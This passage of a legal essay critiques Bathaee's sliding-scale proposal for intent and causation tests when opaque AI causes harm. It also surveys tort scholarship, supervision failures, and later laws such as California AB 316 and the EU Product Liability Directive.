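Bathaee's other nexus test is standing, the constitutional requirement that anyone suing in federal court have an injury "fairly traceable" to the conduct they are challenging. He attributes the causal part of this requirement to a 1976 case, *Simon v. Eastern Kentucky Welfare Rights Organization*. Poor patients sued the tax authorities over a rule that let hospitals keep their tax exemption while offering the poor only emergency care. The Supreme Court held that the patients lacked standing because the hospitals' own choices, rather than the tax rule, might have caused their injury.

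In Bathaee's hypothetical, a federal agency uses a strong black box AI to allocate oil drilling rights on public land and writes regulations based on the results. An oil company gets the plot next to a private landowner's property, and the property is damaged. The landowner sues the agency and must trace the damage to its regulation, which is based on the AI's opaque weighing of many variables.

As in the sentencing example, the difficulty arises before discovery, because a defendant can challenge standing as soon as the plaintiff files the complaint. Even a weak black box would be a problem, since the necessary expert audit could not happen in time. A court must also dismiss the case if the plaintiff later fails to prove standing.

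This is the least convincing of Bathaee's examples. A company drilled next to the landowner's property because the agency had licensed it to, and the drilling damaged the property. The landowner can show this without knowing why the AI picked the plot, because the AI's reasons matter only to what happened before the licence was issued. Courts also demand less at this stage than Bathaee's account implies. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), which he cites, the Supreme Court explained that general allegations of injury may be enough in a complaint. The Court added in a footnote that someone living beside the site of a proposed dam can challenge an agency for licensing the dam without a required environmental study, even if nobody can be certain that the study would have changed the decision.

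### Whether the carelessness mattered

Later tort scholars have focused on a causal problem that none of Bathaee's examples raises. When a company's carelessly trained system injures someone, the victim must show that the carelessness caused the injury. This is hard to show because, as Herbosch points out, a well-trained system also makes mistakes and might have caused the same injury.

Suppose a properly trained diagnostic tool would miss 20 tumours among 10,000 patients, and a carelessly trained one misses 30. Carelessness accounts for a third of the missed tumours, but nobody knows which ones. For each patient, the chance that carelessness was to blame is 33 per cent, which is below the "more likely than not" standard, so all 30 lose their cases. If the careless tool had missed 50, the chance would be 60 per cent and all 50 would win, including the 20 whose tumours a properly trained tool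 would also have missed.

Kim, who writes mainly about European law, argues that courts should try their existing rules for uncertain causes before anyone reinvents tort law. One such rule, proportional liability, would let each of the 30 patients recover a third of their losses. Kim attributes the difficulty of proving causation less to opacity than to the number of people who build, train and operate a system, any of whom may have contributed to the harm. The Bathaee article Kim cites is a different one, a 2020 article on AI and opinions, which Kim lists among proposals for strict liability.

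American courts have a similar rule, loss of chance, which compensates patients whose doctors reduced their odds of recovery. Herbosch would extend it to other victims of AI, but notes that courts apply it mainly in medical malpractice cases. If a properly trained version of the tool exists, an expert may also be able to run the 30 scans through it and see which tumours it finds, which is impossible with a human doctor.

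Ramakrishnan is more optimistic about American judges. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites Bathaee and Selbst for the view that opacity is a formidable obstacle to negligence claims, but rejects that view. It argues that courts can judge a developer by its policies, its decision to release a model and the model's safety record, just as they judge careless people without understanding the brain. Ramakrishnan concedes that linking the carelessness to the injury is harder, but points out that courts often relax the proof they require when the defendant was clearly at fault. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor was last seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing, and the ship's captain made no attempt to rescue him. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, yet the court awarded full damages. But this leniency depends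 on the judge, so it gives a victim less security than a fixed rule would.

Ramakrishnan also proposes two changes to negligence law. The first would let a jury infer that a developer was careless from the model's behaviour alone, if that behaviour was plainly unacceptable, such as encouraging a child to commit suicide. This would make fault easier to prove, but not causation. The second would give developers a duty to prevent some purely financial and emotional harm, which negligence law mostly does not cover. Without that change, investors who lost money to Bathaee's trading system might have no negligence claim even if its workings were clear.

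The first chatbot lawsuits have raised causal questions of a different kind. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida treated a chatbot as a product and refused to dismiss the case. The companies agreed to settle it and four others in January 2026. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of a teenage boy who killed himself alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI responded to the complaint by saying that he was already mentally ill. That raises the question of what he would have done without the chatbot, which examining the model could not settle.

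## The sliding scale and the remedies it was meant to replace

Before proposing his own remedy, Bathaee rejects two simpler ones. Legislators could require every AI system to meet a minimum standard of transparency, or they could impose strict liability, under which whoever builds or uses a system pays for the harm it causes, even if they were careful.

### Transparency rules and strict liability

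Bathaee doubts that engineers could meet a transparency standard. A factory can fit a filter to comply with a limit on a chemical, but neural networks may become harder to understand as they grow larger and work better. A limit on opacity could then effectively ban improvement, or encourage companies to evade the rule. Regulators would also be choosing between designs, and might force a developer to use a smaller network that performs worse. And the cost of compliance would favour the large firms that already employed much of the available talent. Bathaee still accepts that rules on careful design or on what a system may do could be necessary.

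These objections apply to rules about how a system works inside. They have little force against a duty to keep a copy of the system, a log of its actions and its test results, because that duty would not dictate the system's design. Selbst goes further and thinks negligence law may be unable to adapt to AI unless legislation first requires systems to be interpretable.

Bathaee argues that strict liability makes sense only when a maker can predict the harm. A manufacturer with years of injury reports can redesign a product or insure against claims. The creator of a black box may have no idea what it will do, and so cannot take the right precautions or decide how much risk to run. The threat of ruinous claims would keep small firms out of the market, while large ones could absorb the cost.

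But an insurer needs to know how often a system causes harm and how much the harm costs, not why it happens. If a system makes 20 harmful errors in 100,000 realistic test runs, the insurer can set a premium without explaining any of them. Testing is less useful for new kinds of failure, or when thousands of copies fail at once.

Strict liability can also do some good when nobody can make a system any safer. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell pointed out that under a negligence rule, people who take reasonable care have no reason to do less of a risky activity, because they pay nothing for the accidents that still happen. Under strict liability they do have a reason, because they pay for every accident. In an invented example, a careful firm can run an opaque trading system in three markets, costing other people an average of 4 a year in each.

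| Market | Firm's profit | Harm to others | Enters under negligence? | Enters under strict liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 6 | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 3 | 4 | Yes | No |

The system does more harm than good in market C, and only strict liability keeps the firm out. The firm needs a rough idea of the average harm but does not need to foresee any particular trade. The argument is weaker for a firm with too little money to pay damages, unless the law also requires it to buy insurance.

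Many tort scholars draw the opposite lesson from opacity. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld describes their reasoning that if victims cannot prove negligence or a defect, the companies that sell AI commercially should pay for all the harm and insure themselves. Geistfeld thinks this mainstream theory biases the analysis in favour of strict liability. According to the British Columbia Law Institute's *Release of Report on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, an institute committee also declined to treat strict liability as the sole solution and recommended adapting existing tort law.

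### Borrowing from the law of employers

Bathaee takes his alternative from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Under the rule of respondeat superior, an employer is liable for wrongs employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer knew nothing about them. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone gave the example of a tavern servant who sells a customer bad wine. The master never ordered that particular sale, but had given a general command to sell wine. An instruction to make money on the stock market is a similar general command.

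Judges at first hesitated to apply the rule to intentional wrongs, because the employer had not shared the employee's intention. They now apply it if the employee was trying, however misguidedly, to further the employer's business. Employers can also be liable for their own carelessness in hiring, training or supervising employees.

A court that holds a brokerage liable for a broker's fraud attributes the broker's actual intent to the firm. The analogy does not fully extend to AI, because Bathaee accepts that an AI has no intent, so a court would have none to attribute.

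Ayres and Balkin, who do not mention Bathaee, would fill this gap by presuming that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. They would also hold the people who design, maintain and deploy a program to a standard of reasonable care, even where a person acting without AI would be liable only if they acted recklessly, knowingly or purposely. They argue that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with a program. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, likewise calls it a fallacy to treat AI as an agent without a principal, but thinks existing tort rules are flexible enough.

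Ayres and Balkin apply one standard of care to every program, with higher duties only where the law already imposes them on people. Bathaee instead varies the standard according to how closely people supervise the system and how well they can understand it.

| | Transparent | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| **More supervision** | Existing tests of intent and causation | Using an opaque system counts as evidence of intent and of foreseeable harm |
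| **Less supervision** | Relaxed tests, with liability for negligence | Broad liability, with the creator or user bearing the risks of opacity |

### The trading system under the four rules

Bathaee's retweeting trading system, whose designer gave it only the goal of making money, can serve as an example for each part of this table. The system he describes is opaque, so the transparent column needs a hypothetical version whose strategy an expert can read.

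Suppose a trader approves every order and retweet that the readable twin suggests. The trader can see that the twin bets against a company and then retweets bad news about the company without checking whether the news is true. Investors could prove scienter in the ordinary way, from the strategy, the approvals and the trader's e-mails. If the trader supervises the opaque original instead, the investors have no readable strategy to put in evidence. The trader might have approved a false retweet innocently in the first week. After months in which retweets preceded profits, approving them unread would be evidence of recklessness, but the investors would still have to persuade a court that the trader was reckless and not merely careless.

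Suppose both versions run unattended. With the readable version, investors need only show negligence. The designer could have read the strategy before launch and blocked retweets of unverified stories, but did neither. With the opaque original, a court would consider whether it was reasonable to connect such a system to Twitter and leave it unsupervised. If it was not, the designer is liable for the crash, even if they neither foresaw nor intended it.

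Bathaee's prose does not quite match his table. He describes his last two cases as a system that is "autonomous but supervised" and one that is both autonomous and unsupervised, without saying whether either is transparent. So the readable twin, if it ran unattended, would get the harshest treatment under the prose but a negligence standard under the table. He also wants automatic liability, like an employer's, wherever an autonomous system could spread harm widely, such as in medical procedures or highly interconnected markets. The table does not account for this danger. A stock exchange is surely such a market, so the designer might be liable for the readable twin even after taking every reasonable precaution.

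Bathaee concedes that automatic liability in dangerous settings would be "functionally equivalent to a strict liability regime". His objections to strict liability are strongest in these settings, since nobody can predict what an opaque and unattended system will do. His best defence is that the designer can still choose whether to deploy it. But that is Shavell's argument about the level of activity, and it supports strict liability in far more cases than Bathaee wants.

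### New tests for intent

Bathaee would accept negligence in place of specific intent in tests of effect intent, which concern whether a person meant to bring about an unlawful result, whenever the AI operates autonomously. He would do the same for gatekeeping tests, so a defendant who challenged an AI-assisted sentence would no longer have to show that an official meant to discriminate. The court would instead consider whether the government had trained, tested or deployed the system so carelessly that the defendant should get access to the evidence, and whether the policy deserved constitutional scrutiny.

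Bathaee makes no exception for crimes such as spoofing. If negligence were enough, a designer could go to prison for failing to test a program properly. Ayres and Balkin say lawmakers often require a guilty state of mind because fear of liability may otherwise deter people from lawful and valuable conduct. They argue that this concern disappears with AI because a program cannot be deterred in that way, but its designer can be. Their two worked examples, defamation and copyright, mostly concern money, and negligence is much easier to defend as a basis for compensation than for a prison sentence.

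Bathaee would shift the burden of proof for basis intent, which concerns a person's reasons. If a bank relied on autonomous black-box appraisals, its reliance alone would be initial evidence that it lacked a sufficient justification, "apart from the past accuracy of the AI". The bank would then have to prove the appraisals were justified.

Yet he rejects the same shift in the burden of proof for reliance, arguing that it only makes the other side prove the impossible. The two positions are compatible if the burden should fall on whoever chose the opaque system. The bank chose its appraisal software and could have used human appraisers, but the company that lied to a fund had no say in how the fund picked its investments.

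Bathaee's wording leaves unclear whether the bank can meet its burden by showing past accuracy. Suppose the bank shows that its network's appraisals of 10,000 houses came within 4 per cent of the sale price on average, and that human appraisers came within 7 per cent. If that evidence is enough, the bank can meet its burden without explaining the network, and the rule mainly penalises banks that did not test. If accuracy does not count, no bank could justify an opaque appraisal, and the rule would in effect ban opaque systems, which Bathaee set out to avoid.

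He returned to this problem in *Artificial Intelligence Opinion Liability* (2020), an article in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*. The article replaces the broad categories of supervision and transparency with more specific facts. Courts would look at how far people supervised the system and deferred to it, how they trained, validated and tested it, and what limits they set in advance. These facts might show that the bank was reckless. But Bathaee now argues that scienter should be sufficient but not necessary for liability, so a bank might be liable for biased training data, for example, without having been reckless. Judges can examine test records and deference more easily than a network's reasoning, but the later version also exposes people who rely on AI opinions to liability in more situations.

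### New tests for causation

Bathaee's proposal would change proximate cause less than he suggests. For an autonomous black box, he would require only that the harm was a foreseeable consequence of deploying such a system unsupervised, not that anyone could have foreseen the particular harm. This is close to what courts already do, since they usually look at the general kind of harm. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on negligence and AI agents, similarly argues that developers should not escape liability merely because the harm came about in a novel or obscure way.

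Bathaee then goes further and says the question is "one of conceivability, not foreseeability". That would remove most of the limit. A designer can conceive of a trading system that breaks into a hospital's computers to profit from the hospital's falling shares, but can also conceive of many other disasters and cannot guard against them all.

Bathaee says both kinds of causation test should change, but he discusses only proximate cause and offers no specific rule for reliance or standing. His sliding scale does not suit reliance, because in those cases the opaque system belongs to the investor who is suing. Relaxing the test would reward the investor for using a system nobody understood or watched. Requiring investors to preserve a copy of the model would address the problem better.

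Standing is a different problem because the requirement comes from the Constitution. Congress can sometimes help plaintiffs by defining new injuries and spelling out how one event leads to another, but it cannot let federal courts hear a case in which the plaintiff has no concrete injury traceable to the defendant. State courts do not have to follow the federal rule, so they could hear some of these claims, though generally not suits against federal agencies.

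### Supervisors who stop watching

Because close supervision protects a company from the lower standards of proof, the scale gives it a reason to put a person in charge, even if that person achieves little. A trader who has to approve 1,000 retweets in an eight-hour day has under 29 seconds for each, and nobody could review orders that a program places and cancels within milliseconds. An employee who clicks "approve" all day might barely improve safety but still force investors to prove scienter.

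People also pay less attention to machines that usually work. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in a 1993 experiment that people monitoring a consistently reliable automated system missed many more of its failures than people whose system varied in reliability. In January 2021 Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 62 people on board. The system controlling engine power had malfunctioned, and the pilots did not notice the growing imbalance between the engines. Indonesian investigators thought trust in the automation might have made the pilots less watchful.

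A supervisor can also be blamed for what is partly the company's fault. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Tschider argues in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology* that a human in the loop cannot make up for poor design.

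An economic model supports the same conclusion. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) compares making developers liable for a system's errors with making its operators liable. In the model, operator liability can be desirable only if it leads operators to monitor the system. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that courts should give credit for supervision only when it works. Courts could look at how often the supervisor rejected a suggestion, how long each review took, and whether the supervisor had the information to spot a mistake. Bathaee's 2020 emphasis on deference allows for this kind of evidence.

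### Proposals and laws since 2018

Choudhuri's *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, a short note from New York University, makes the later proposal closest to Bathaee's. It recommends a "sliding-scale approach" to securities liability based on the AI's purpose and autonomy, the predictability of harm, and the degree of supervision and transparency. Choudhuri does not name Bathaee and could easily have arrived at the same metaphor independently.

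Choudhuri specifies only the two ends of the scale. Strict liability would apply when companies, underwriters or experts use autonomous AI to prepare the registration statement for a share offering without meaningful safeguards, human involvement or an audit trail. Investors would have to prove scienter when AI only helps draft routine disclosures under close supervision. Both ends are close to existing law. A company that issues shares is already strictly liable for false facts in its registration statement, so the change would mainly affect underwriters and experts, who can currently avoid liability by proving reasonable care. Bathaee's trading system lies somewhere between the two ends, and Choudhuri does not say what investors would have to prove there.

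Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner proposed a simpler rule in December 2023. Their Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which Congress did not pass, would have removed the scienter requirement for securities violations involving AI unless the defendant "took reasonable steps" to prevent them. Ayres and Balkin call this strict liability, but the defence of reasonable care makes it closer to negligence with the burden of proof reversed. The Cato Institute objected that the bill would make AI providers liable for their customers' violations.

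California has enacted a narrower measure, Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. But it expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In a California negligence suit, the designer of the trading system could not argue that the system caused the crash autonomously, but could still argue that nobody could have foreseen it. The law does not lower any requirement of intent either, so it does not adopt Bathaee's scale.

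The European Union has gone much further for physical injuries. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Victims do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury.

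The directive makes both defect and causation easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the victim has proved a defect, the court must presume causation if the injury is of a kind the defect typically causes. If technical complexity still makes defect or causation excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the victim shows that it is likely. One example in the preamble is a causal link that the victim could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions.

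In the earlier example of the carelessly trained diagnostic tool, American patients whose tumours it missed would probably all lose, because there was only a one-in-three chance that the bad training had caused any given miss. Under the directive, a patient who proved that the tool was defective could ask the court to presume causation, since such a defect leads to missed tumours. The manufacturer would then have to show that a sound tool would also have missed that patient's tumour. It could do so by running the scan through a properly trained version. Bathaee's objection to burden-shifting implies that such proof is impossible.

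None of this would help the investors in Bathaee's examples, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. In most member states, manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, and a manufacturer might base that defence on an AI system's opacity. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion directive that would have made causation easier to prove in negligence claims about AI, but it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.
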